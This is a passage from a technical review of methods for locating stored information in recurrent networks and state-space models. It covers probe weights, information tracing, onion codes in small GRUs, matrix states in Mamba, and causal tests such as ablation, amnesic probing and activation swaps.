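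They take this as evidence that the probes found features the LSTM uses. I think that is right for the direction as a whole, but the experiment moved all the units at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. The correction also uses the true label, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. The size of the shift is proportional to the probe's weights, so a probe trained with a weaker penalty would have produced a larger shift.

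### Tracing information without weights

If probe weights can move for reasons unrelated to the network, it makes sense to check them against a method that has none. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, look for the units that pass information from input to output. They divide the units into a set $Y_R$ and the rest, $Y_0$, and compute

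$$I_R = H(X_{in}; X_{out}; Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

The method measures the information that the input, the output and a set of units $Y_R$ share, and that the remaining units $Y_0$ lack. An algorithm starts with all units in $Y_R$ and repeatedly moves to $Y_0$ the unit whose removal loses the least of this information. A unit's score is the total information lost by the time it leaves $Y_R$, so the last units to leave have the highest scores. Repeating this at each time step gives a map of scores by unit and time step.

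The networks they studied answered at least 98% of cases correctly, so the input property and the output were nearly the same thing. Call it $s$, and let $Y$ be all the units together. The formula then reduces to roughly

$$I_R \approx I(s; Y) - I(s; Y_0)$$

The method therefore first removes the unit that reveals the least about $s$ by itself. A suppressor unit reveals nothing by itself, so it is removed first and scores zero, which is an advantage over probe weights. The method handles equally informative units less well. Tiny differences determine the order in which it removes them, and those removed later get higher scores. If that order changes between time steps, information will seem to have moved between units when it hasn't.

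Hintze and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 12 units, using 20 networks per condition. In one task, the network received three separate bits and had to output them after a delay. In the other, it received input showing a moving block and later had to output the block's size, direction and brightness. The delay was either fixed at 1 to 5 steps or varied at random within that range.

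In the GRUs and LSTMs, information settled within about three steps and then stayed in the same units. In plain networks trained with a fixed delay, it moved from unit to unit at each step, but plain networks trained with random delays kept it in place much as the gated ones did. A likely reason is that the output layer reads the state through one fixed set of weights, like a pooled probe. If the answer may be due at any step, it has to be readable through those weights at every step, while with a fixed delay it only has to be readable at the step when it is due.

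Hintze and colleagues suggest that the movement reflects plain networks' difficulty in preserving information. But in these experiments, the networks with moving information still answered at least 98% of cases correctly at the delay they had trained on. The movement did no harm there, and calling it random diffusion, as Hintze and colleagues do at one point, seems wrong.

They checked that the units mattered by setting groups of them to zero. Removing the units with the highest scores for one property damaged that property more than the other two. The separation was incomplete, because many units carried more than one property and each property was spread over several units. They acknowledge that both tasks are simple, and a search over 12 units is weak evidence of how the estimates would behave with 650.

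The stability of gated networks in this study seems to contradict Lei and colleagues' finding that codes in GRUs and LSTMs changed from step to step, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. After the last bit, Hintze and colleagues' networks received only zeros and had nothing new to store. Lei and colleagues' N-back networks received a new object at every step and had to keep it distinct from the earlier ones. Processing a sentence falls between these two tasks, so neither result justifies assuming that codes for language are stable.

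Per-step probes can also be compared with other measures. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, trained a 20-unit LSTM to predict the direction of a monkey's reach from its brain activity. Linear probes were more accurate on later steps than on earlier ones, and a separate estimate of mutual information showed the same pattern. But the early inputs also mattered, since hiding either the early or the late inputs made the network far less accurate. Late states were the easiest to decode because they had accumulated evidence from the whole sequence, so their higher probe accuracy does not show when that evidence arrived.

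Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured how long each unit retains any information about earlier text. They used the language model that Lakretz and colleagues had studied and 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*. They made a second version of each sentence by replacing its first part with unrelated text from elsewhere in the novel. When the shared second part begins, a unit's activation still differs between the two versions. The unit's timescale is the number of words it takes for that difference to fall by half.

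Of the 635 second-layer units with measurable timescales, about 70% had timescales under 3 words and only about 13% over 7 words. Most units should therefore drop out of a per-step map of this network within a few words of the subject. If they don't, the probe may be using them for something other than their memory.

The timescales don't show what information a unit stores or how long it can store it. Units 776 and 988, which hold grammatical number until the verb, had timescales of only about 3 words, compared with about 7 for unit 1150. Chien and colleagues cut the sentences at a comma followed by "and", where a new clause often has a new subject and the old number is no longer needed. When the replaced text ended with a full stop instead, most units showed little trace of that text.

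## Codes that weights on units cannot locate

The methods described so far treat each unit as a possible storage location. That makes sense for an LSTM, but in a fully linear recurrent network the choice of units is arbitrary. A small GRU can store several items in the same units, distinguished only by their magnitude. The recurrent layers of current language models have a matrix as their state, and a probe can extract information from it that the model can't retrieve in one step.

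### When any mixture of units would do

Take a recurrent network with no gates and no function $f$:

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t, \qquad y_t = V h_t$$

Choose any invertible matrix $T$, and replace $W$ by $TWT^{-1}$, $U$ by $TU$ and $V$ by $VT^{-1}$. If the old state was $h_{t-1}$ and the new one is $Th_{t-1}$, then after the next input the new state is

$$TWT^{-1}\,T h_{t-1} + TU x_t = T h_t$$

and the output is $VT^{-1}\,T h_t = V h_t$, as before. The two networks respond identically to every input. But a probe with weights $w$ on the old units needs the weights $(T^{-1})^\top w$ on the new ones.

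Suppose unit 1 carries the subject's number and keeps 90% of its value at each step, while unit 2 carries something about recent words and keeps 50%. Let $T$ be a rotation by 45°. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad TWT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the probe weights for number change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The first network has a number unit and the second doesn't, although they compute the same thing. In the other direction, one can choose $T$ so that whatever direction a probe finds becomes a single unit.

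Activation patterns don't solve this, because the units' covariances with the label change from $c$ to $Tc$. Ablation doesn't either, because setting unit 1 to zero removes number completely from the first network, but in the second it leaves half the signal and mixes it with the information about recent words. Unlike in the rotating code, the direction here stays the same from step to step within one network, but its description in terms of units is arbitrary.

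Elementwise gates remove most of this freedom. If the gates of a GRU keep 90% of unit 1 and 50% of unit 2, the same operation in the rotated coordinates is a matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, which adds a fifth of each unit's value to the other. Elementwise gates can't mix units this way, so the rotated network is no longer a GRU. As long as the gates can take different values, $T$ can only reorder and rescale the units, and the tanh rules out any rescaling except flipping a unit's sign. The units of an LSTM or GRU are therefore fixed by the network, except for their order and signs.

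A separate decay for each coordinate has a similar effect in a linear network. If $W$ is diagonal and its diagonal entries all differ, any $T$ that mixes units makes it non-diagonal. Almost any fixed $W$ can be put in this form by using its eigenvectors as coordinates, although some coordinates may be complex. These coordinates give a linear network a natural set of units, one for each rate of decay, and a map in them at least shows how long the network will keep what the probe found.

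Gates allow a network to treat its units differently but don't force it to. If all the gates rise and fall together, they act as a single number, which is the same in every set of coordinates. To check whether the units are special, one can multiply the stored states by a random rotation and refit the probe. A ridge probe on raw values scores the same afterwards, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights. If ten units held most of the weight before the rotation and it takes hundreds to hold as much afterwards, the original units are special. If the weights are equally spread out in both cases, ranking the units by weight only ranks arbitrary axes.

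### Several items in the same units

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe small GRUs whose gates do move together. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30. Each network read the whole sequence and then a marker, after which it had to output the symbols in order, with each output fed back as the next input. The team used a million training sequences and trained five networks at each of six state sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units.

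In this version of the GRU, a gate near 1 lets new input in and a gate near 0 keeps the old content. In the networks with 1,024 units, the gates shut sharply, at different positions in the sequence for different units. A unit whose gate shuts after the third symbol keeps a record of that symbol, and a map of probe weights could locate that record. In the networks with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together. The same units store every symbol, each at a smaller scale than the one before.

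Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation and built a toy model to show how it works. If $e(i_j)$ is the vector for the symbol at position $j$, the state after the sequence is

$$h = e(i_1) + 0.4\,e(i_2) + 0.16\,e(i_3) + \dots$$

The first symbol dominates because the scales of all the later ones add up to less than 0.67, so the output layer picks it. When the network receives this symbol back as input, it subtracts $e(i_1)$ from the state. The second symbol then dominates, and the process repeats through the sequence.

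In a version of this code with one unit, a linear probe's only input is the unit's value, $h = s_1 + 0.4 s_2 + 0.16 s_3$, where each of the three stored values $s_i$ is +1 or −1.

| Stored value | Accuracy of the best threshold on $h$ | Accuracy after subtracting the earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 100% | 100% |
| $s_2$ | 75% | 100% |
| $s_3$ | 63% | 100% |

All three probes correctly put their weight on the same unit, but the weights do not show what separates the three values. With many units, the weight vectors for different positions would be roughly parallel.

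Csordás and colleagues trained several probes on the real networks to recover the whole sequence from the final state. One was linear, one had a hidden layer, and one was a GRU that had to produce the sequence without receiving its own outputs. Another, the onion probe, identified the dominant symbol, subtracted a learned vector for that symbol, scaled for its position, and repeated these steps until it reached the end of the sequence.

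They also intervened on the state. They used a version of distributed alignment search to learn a rotation of the state and assign each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one sequence's state into another's and checked whether the GRU repeated the mixed sequence exactly. A second version assigned coordinates to pairs of neighbouring symbols. The onion intervention replaced a symbol by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for the position. The table gives all scores in per cent.

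| Units in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU repeats the sequence correctly | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| GRU probe without its own outputs | 10 | 25 | 86 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Intervention on single positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
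| Intervention on pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion intervention | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The probe scores appear to count whole sequences, since the linear probe scores 1% and guessing a single symbol would be right 3% of the time. Despite its low score, the linear probe should recover the first symbol, because the GRU's own output layer is also linear and has to do the same.

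Adding a hidden layer to the probe, the usual response to a low linear score, raised the score only from 1% to 4% in the networks with 64 units. The probe that succeeded removed the symbols in order. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the onion intervention's scaling parameters instead of learning them, its accuracy fell to 21%, so the scale for each position matters.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use this code to save space. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations (they give 300), far more than the 64 independent directions available in 64 units, while an onion code needs to distinguish only 30. Their control shows that space is not the whole explanation. They trained other GRUs that received only padding, instead of their own outputs, while repeating the sequence. With 64 units, these networks solved the task perfectly and a linear probe recovered 89%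 of the sequences, so that many units can evidently hold a mostly linear code. The onion code seems to appear when the network is small and also receives its own outputs as input, which it needs to peel off the layers.

In the networks with 256 units, a linear probe recovers 89% of the sequences, so someone mapping "the third symbol" would find weights that predict it well. But replacing single positions works only 18% of the time, compared with 97% for pairs. These networks apparently store the third symbol together with its neighbours, and the probe's weights capture only part of that combined representation.

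The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, where each position has its own units. Its learned scale can differ between units, so it can probably reproduce the effect of gates that close at different positions. Its success alone is therefore not evidence of an onion code. The evidence for an onion code in the small networks is that the intervention succeeds there while all the linear methods fail.

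An ordinary linear probe can reveal such a code. If a probe for the second item does poorly on all the data but well among sequences that share the same first item, the items are probably stored on top of each other. In the one-unit example, $s_2$ is only 75% decodable overall, but when $s_1 = +1$, a threshold at $h = 1$ separates its two values perfectly. With 30 symbols, each group of sequences sharing a first item contains only a thirtieth of the data, so this test needs a lot more data than plotting the gates.

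The evidence comes from small GRUs trained on one artificial task, and Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether networks trained on real data would use such a code. The code suits a network that must retrieve items in their original order or in reverse, but not one that must retrieve any item at any time. It would help little with tracking a single yes-or-no property such as subject number. It might help more with a sentence that has several nested clauses, since the verbs must agree in number with their subjects in reverse order.

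### What one query can read

In linear-attention and state-space models, each head of a recurrent layer has a matrix $S$ as its state. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write the update and output of Mamba-2, one widely used model of this kind, as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

For every token, the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, each of them a list of numbers. The product $k_t v_t^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the key's $a$-th number times the value's $b$-th. The decay $\alpha_t$ is a single number between 0 and 1. Applying the update repeatedly gives

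$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\Big)\, k_i v_i^\top$$

so the state is a sum of key-value products in which older tokens have faded more. The query retrieves

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\Big) (k_i^\top q_t)\, v_i$$

which is mostly made up of the values whose keys resemble the query.

The rows of $S$ correspond to coordinates of the keys, and in Mamba-2's equations these coordinates are as arbitrary as the units of a linear network. Multiplying every key by an invertible matrix $A$ and every query by $(A^{-1})^\top$ turns $S$ into $AS$ and leaves all the outputs the same. Other updates allow fewer such transformations. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, erases what the state holds under the current key before it writes a new value, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) also gives each key coordinate its own decay.

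| Layer | Decay | Changes to the key coordinates that leave the outputs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | One number per head | Any invertible matrix |
| Gated DeltaNet | One number per head, plus erasing | Rotations and reflections |
| KDA | One number per key coordinate, plus erasing | Reordering and sign flips |

Interpreting rows of the state is therefore better justified for KDA than for Mamba-2. Hatamizadeh and colleagues propose a layer, Gated DeltaNet-2, that also has a separate write gate for each value coordinate, so its columns are meaningful too. Their equations omit some steps, such as kernel maps and output gates. Where these steps act on each coordinate separately, a real model has less freedom than the table suggests.

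A probe on a matrix state can also read more than the model does at any one step. Suppose that a later part of the model takes a weighted sum of the output, with weights $u$. It receives

$$u^\top o_t = q_t^\top S_t u = \sum_{a,b} q_a u_b S_{ab}$$

The weight on entry $(a, b)$ is the product $q_a u_b$. A matrix of such products has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. For a head with a 128 × 128 state, $q$ and $u$ together have 256 numbers, but only 255 are free because doubling $q$ and halving $u$ leaves every weight unchanged.

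A linear probe on the flattened state has a separate weight for each of the 16,384 entries. These weights form a matrix $M$ that can have any rank up to 128, and a matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices. Such a probe can therefore combine up to 128 different queries.

A 2 × 2 state is enough to show the difference. Let $s$ be the subject's number, +1 or −1, and let

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} s + d & e \\ f & s - d \end{pmatrix}$$

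where $d$, $e$ and $f$ are independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A probe on all four entries can add the two diagonal ones, which cancels $d$ and gives $2s$, so it is always correct. Its weight matrix has rank two. A single query can't add the diagonal entries without also bringing in $e$ and $f$. The best fixed query and readout are correct only 68% of the time.

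The model could still access the number by making different queries at two tokens and adding the results in a later layer. The rank of $M$ is better understood as the number of queries needed. Unlike the individual weights, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because multiplying $M$ by invertible matrices on either side leaves its rank unchanged.

It therefore makes more sense to plot a probe's score against its rank than to sort 16,384 entries by weight. One fits a probe of the form $q^\top S u$ with learned $q$ and $u$, then a sum of two such terms, then four, and compares them with the unrestricted probe. Computing the rank of the unrestricted probe's weight matrix doesn't work, because noise usually gives it full rank. The restricted fits are not convex, so each needs several random starts. A probe on $o_t$ shows only what the model's actual queries retrieve.

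### A state that looked empty

How one reads the matrix affects the most pessimistic result on Mamba states. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, hoped the state of a frozen Mamba model with 130 million parameters would summarize the sentence it had just read. They trained small probes with one hidden layer on different vectors from the model and, for comparison, from RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size.

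One of their tests was CoLA, where the probe judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA score is a correlation, so 0 is no better than giving the same answer every time and 1 is perfect. They also measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different sentences in another dataset, STS-B, where 1 means all the vectors point in the same direction.

| Vector for the sentence | Average cosine similarity (STS-B) | CoLA score |
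|---|---|---|
| Mamba, outputs at the ends of 32-token patches | 0.9999 | 0.246 |
| Mamba, average of all outputs | 0.9966 | 0.253 |
| Mamba, final recurrent state | 0.9992 | 0.000 |
| RoBERTa, CLS token | 0.9985 | 0.265 |
| RoBERTa, average of all outputs | 0.9839 | 0.475 |

The probe on the final state classified all 1,043 test sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that were not, and its score was exactly zero with each of three random seeds. Wagh and Singh conclude that the state points in nearly the same direction whatever the sentence, so the probe's input is almost constant.

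The table doesn't support this explanation. The patch outputs are even more alike than the final states, yet a probe on them scores 0.246. The similarity figures are also hard to reconcile, because in a separate comparison of ten unrelated sentences the average outputs had a similarity of 0.453 instead of 0.9966.

A high cosine similarity mainly shows that the vectors share a large common part. At a similarity of 0.9992, the part specific to each sentence is about 3% as long as the common part. Standardising each coordinate across sentences would remove the common part and scale the rest up to a normal size. Wagh and Singh's probe instead started with layer normalisation, which rescales each sentence's vector using only that vector's own numbers and so keeps the common part.

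The probe also never received the whole state. Each channel of this model's state has 16 entries, and Wagh and Singh averaged them before probing. Averaging is the same as reading the state with one fixed query that gives every entry a weight of 1/16. Mamba computes a new query for every token, and there is no reason to expect a constant one to retrieve anything useful. Even so, a probe on this average reached 79.0% accuracy on film-review sentiment in a single run, which would be impossible if the average were the same for every review. Their experiment shows that this fixed readout summarizes a sentence poorly, but it does not show that the state has lost the sentence's information.

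Other work on the same size of Mamba model recovered much of a text from its final state. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second Mamba to reproduce the text from the frozen model's state. The overlap between the original and the reconstruction, measured by ROUGE F1 (100 is a perfect match), was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. The decoder was a full language model and also received the state of Mamba's convolution layers, so these scores are weak evidence of what a linear probe on the recurrent state could read. But they make it very unlikely that the model had lost the information in a sentence as short as those in CoLA.

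The reconstructions also left out numbers more often than any other part of speech, omitting 50.8% of them in news text cut into pieces of 256 tokens. For a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, they omitted 22.7%. So when a probe fails to find a number in a long text, the state may no longer contain it.

### Reading every entry

Linear probes on the full state find specific facts. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) told two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whose profession to remember, then gave them a list of names and professions. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on the states after that person's entry to predict which of 20 professions it was. They flattened the layer's whole state and standardised each element.

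The probes could decode the profession, and did so more accurately and in earlier layers when the word "target" preceded the entry. Adding the word also improved the models' own answers, and it more than doubled one model's accuracy in a version of the task with long lists of phone numbers.

These probes can show which layers the profession can be decoded from, but their weights cannot show where in a layer's state it is encoded. Each layer's state has 128 heads of 64 × 128 entries, so the probe has 1,048,576 weights for each profession. Yarden and colleagues trained it on 12,000 lists with at most 64 states from each, or no more than 768,000 examples. With fewer examples than weights and no penalty on the weights, the data do not determine them. The held-out accuracy is still valid because they kept all the states from each list on the same side of the split.

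*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* computes how strongly a small change in each entry of the state would affect the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. These averages convert a state into a vector that the model's own output layer can turn into a ranking of the vocabulary. The method, called a Jacobian lens, can't memorise labels because it doesn't fit any weights to them.

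The test prompts require an intermediate step that the text doesn't name. For example, a question about the US state where the Space Needle stands may lead the model to think of Seattle. The score depends on how high the intermediate word ranks in the best layer. It is 1 if the word always comes first and 0 if it never makes the top 100. These are the results for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters:

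| Task | Residual stream | State | State with shuffled entries | Residual stream and state combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with two steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
| Rhymes in poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Associations | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
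| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

Shuffling the entries of the state before applying the lens removes most of the score, except in poetry, where about half of a very low score remains. The lens therefore depends on which entry holds which number. The coordinates could still be arbitrary, because a change of basis would alter both the state and the lens, while shuffling alters only the state.

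The state's advantage over the residual stream may be related to rank. At a single token, the direct path from the state to the output runs through that token's query, so its sensitivities form a rank-one matrix for each head. Averaging these matrices over thousands of tokens with different queries can produce a matrix of much higher rank. The lens can then combine information that no single query would return, while the residual stream contains only what the model's queries have already retrieved.

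It is easy to underestimate what a state holds by applying the lens to too few layers. After a Mamba-1 model had read most of a list of 80 words, the lens ranked an average of only 0.3 of the earlier words among its top five when applied to a sample of the layers, and 7.5 when applied to all 63 layers that have a lens. For Mamba-2, going from 23 layers to 63 raised the average from 3.1 to 6.7.

For the Space Needle prompt, the lens applied to one middle layer's state ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer over the words "its northern border", then returned at the end. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never entered the top 100 for the state. It appeared only in the residual stream, near the end of the prompt, and the model correctly answered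 5.

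## Testing a localisation by changing the state

If ten units carry the subject's number at "car", then changing those units just after the network reads "car" should change whether it outputs "greet" or "greets". Ablation switches the units off. Removal deletes only the decoded property from the state. A swap gives the units the values they would have had with a subject of the other number. The evidence gets stronger in that order, because each test leaves fewer other explanations for a change in the output.

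### Ablating the top-ranked units

The simplest test is to set the top $k$ units (say, ten) to zero, run the network up to the verb and count how often it still gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Setting any ten units to zero does some harm, so one repeats the test with many random sets of the same size, as Lakretz and colleagues did for their syntax units. If 12 of 1,000 random sets do at least as much damage as the top ten, the p-value is about 0.013. The random sets should come from the same layer and contain units with activations of similar typical magnitude, since zeroing units whose activations stay within ±0.01 changes almost nothing.

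If zeroing the top units does more damage than zeroing the random sets, the choice of verb depends on the top units more than on most units, but they do not necessarily carry number. For example, zeroing unit 1150 in Lakretz and colleagues' network could make the network lose the subject's number only because that unit helps to control the number units' gates. It also helps to count other errors, because if the network starts to choose wrong tenses and prepositions too, the units probably have a more general function.

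A null result is weaker evidence, because other units may hold the same information. Refitting a probe to the remaining units can check this. If the probe still decodes number, the network may be using those units instead. If the probe fails and the network still chooses the right verb, either the network keeps number in a form that a linear probe can't read or it doesn't need the state at that step.

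### Zero, the average or a borrowed value

A unit may never take the value zero. Suppose a unit's hidden value $h$ is 0.8 after plural subjects and 0.6 after singular ones, and that the unit adds $10(h - 0.7)$ to the network's preference for "greet" over "greets".

| Value given to the unit | Contribution, plural subject | Contribution, singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | +1 | −1 |
| Zero | −7 | −7 |
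| The average, 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Its value from a sentence with the other number | −1 | +1 |

Zeroing the unit deletes number, but it also pushes every sentence towards "greets" seven times as hard as the unit ever does in normal use, which could overrule other units that still encode the right number. A second unit that stays at 0.7 in every sentence would cause the same push when zeroed, although it carries no information. Replacing the second unit's value with its average, or with its value from another sentence, changes nothing.

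The average should come from the same time step, because an LSTM's states drift as it processes input. If a unit is always near +0.9 or −0.9 and averages 0, the average is a value the unit never takes, so a value from another sentence is a better replacement. However, an LSTM's cell state usually starts at zero, so for a memory cell that later holds ±0.9, zero may be close to the value that represents "nothing stored yet".

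### Removing what the probe reads

Amnesic probing removes a property from the whole state, so copies in other units can't hide its importance as they can in an ablation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the method. If $w$ is a probe's weight vector and $h$ is the state with its mean subtracted, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$$

After this edit, the probe's weighted sum is zero for every sentence. A new probe may still predict the label, so Elazar and colleagues use iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP fits another probe to the edited states, removes its direction too, and repeats until the latest probe's accuracy is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

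The earlier example of a suppressor unit shows why one round of removal may not be enough. With $h_1 = s + d$ and $h_2 = d$, where $s$ is number and $d$ is an unrelated quantity of variance 1, the best probe has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves $s/2 + d$ in both units. A probe can still decode number with 69% accuracy, and unit 2 now carries information about number that it didn't have before. A second round removes everything, including $d$.

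*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two other removal methods. Mean projection removes the direction between the classes' average states, which here is the activation pattern (1, 0). LEACE makes the smallest change to the states, in mean squared terms, that prevents a linear probe from recovering the property.

| Removal | Unit 1 afterwards | Unit 2 afterwards | Mean squared change |
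|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's direction, once | $s/2 + d$ | $s/2 + d$ | 0.5 |
| INLP | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean projection | 0 | $d$ | 2 |
| LEACE | $d$ | $d$ | 1 |

In this example, only LEACE deletes number without deleting anything else. INLP would damage the output of a network that needed $d$, even if that network never used number.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls for such side effects. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the correct label as an extra input and retrains the output layer, to test whether the label alone restores the lost accuracy. They studied BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after they edited its last layer. Before any edit, it predicted 94% correctly.

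| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
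| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe easily finds where phrases start and end, but removing this information doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result: removing it with INLP lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by only about 4. The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the 87-point drop suggests, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive. Restoring the dependency labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too. For the other properties, accuracy returned to at least 92.7%.

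In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, accuracy before any edit was about 57%, and removing dependency labels lowered accuracy exactly as much as removing random directions. By their rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

A positive result shows that the output depends on the property or on something that varies with it. It doesn't show which units matter, because the removed directions usually involve all of them. To test a location, one can remove the property from only the ten named units and compare the damage with that caused by removing it from all 650. Similar damage supports the claimed location if removing the property from ten random units does little damage.

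If removing a property drops the probe to chance but leaves the output unchanged, the output doesn't need the linear form of the property at that step. The network may still use a nonlinear form. Elazar and colleagues found signs of this when they removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers. Probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, so those layers had rebuilt most of what a linear probe could no longer find. Removal can also fail when the direction was fitted at a different step. In the code that turns by 30° at each step, a direction fitted at one step is perpendicular to the code three steps later, so removing it there deletes none of the property.

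### Swapping values between two sentences

A swap tests for a specific change in the output, not just for damage. The experimenter copies the named units' values at "car" from a run on "the boy near the car" into a run on "the boys near the car", then lets the second run continue. If those units carry the number that the verb depends on, the network's preference should move from "greet" to "greets", and the reverse swap should move it from "greets" to "greet". General damage would be unlikely to produce both changes.

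Copying the named units between "the boys near the car" and "the girls near the car" is a useful control, because the verb should stay plural. If it doesn't, the units also carry something else that affects the verb. The opposite swap, which is equally useful, copies all the other units from the singular sentence and leaves the named ones alone. If "greet" is still more probable than "greets", the network takes number from the named units and hardly at all from the rest. Together with a successful swap of the named units, this result is about the best evidence for a location that an intervention can provide.

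To swap a direction and not whole units, one can use the edit that Emneby and colleagues applied to Llama when they chose their penalty by intervention:

$$\Delta h = (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

Here $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. Setting its entries outside the named units to zero and then rescaling it confines the test to those units.

A swap can have a partial effect without changing the verb. Suppose ten units each add 1 to the preference for "greet" over "greets" after a plural subject and subtract 1 after a singular one. Swapping three of them lowers the preference from 10 to 4, so the network still chooses "greet". Swapping six lowers it to −2. Someone who counted only changed verbs would conclude that the first three units don't matter. The difference between the two verbs' log-probabilities shows the partial effect.

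A swap can also create a state that the network would never reach by itself, with singular values in ten units and plural values in the other 640. But each swapped value is at least one that its unit normally takes, whereas zero often isn't.

### Once or throughout, in $c$ or in $h$

In an LSTM, the same swap can change the verb or have no effect, depending on which part of the state one edits. For example, the memory unit stores number in its cell from "boys" onwards, but its output gate stays shut until "car", the last word before the verb.

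| What one swaps | Effect |
|---|---|
| $h$ at "near" | None, because $h$ is 0 for both numbers there |
| $c$ at "near" | The verb changes, because the cell keeps the new value |
| $h$ at "car" | The verb changes, but the cell still holds the old number |
| $c$ at "car", without recomputing $h$ | None on this verb, because the output layer receives the old $h$ |

The first row could lead someone to reject a correct map of the cell state. Recomputing $h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$ after every change to $c_t$ avoids the problem in the last row. Otherwise the choice between $c$ and $h$ is the same as for probing, and the edit should change whichever one the map describes.

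The experimenter must also choose between editing the state once and editing it at every step. A single edit tests whether the unit mattered at that moment, but the network may undo it. Suppose two units $u$ and $v$ both store grammatical number and refresh each other, so that each becomes $\tanh(2u + 2v)$ at the next step. After a plural subject, both are close to 1.

| Edit at one step | Both units one step later | Two steps later |
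|---|---|---|
| Set $u$ to 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Swap $u$ to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap both to −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

After the first edit, $u$ recovers almost completely within one step. Even if one holds $u$ at 0 throughout, $v$ stays at 0.96. Swapping $u$ alone erases number without reversing it, and only swapping both makes the subject singular. (In a real network, a tiny difference would push the units in the second row one way or the other.)

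Editing at every step stops an ablated unit from recovering, but it no longer shows when the unit mattered, and it takes the network further from its normal operation. It therefore makes sense to run both a single edit and a repeated one. If only the repeated edit has an effect, the network probably restored the value after the single one. Redundant units or later input can supply that value. Once the network has read "greet", for instance, the verb itself shows that the subject was plural. No such input interfered with Giulianelli and colleagues' single correction after the subject, because they measured its effect at the verb.

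### Probe weights against the output in one transformer

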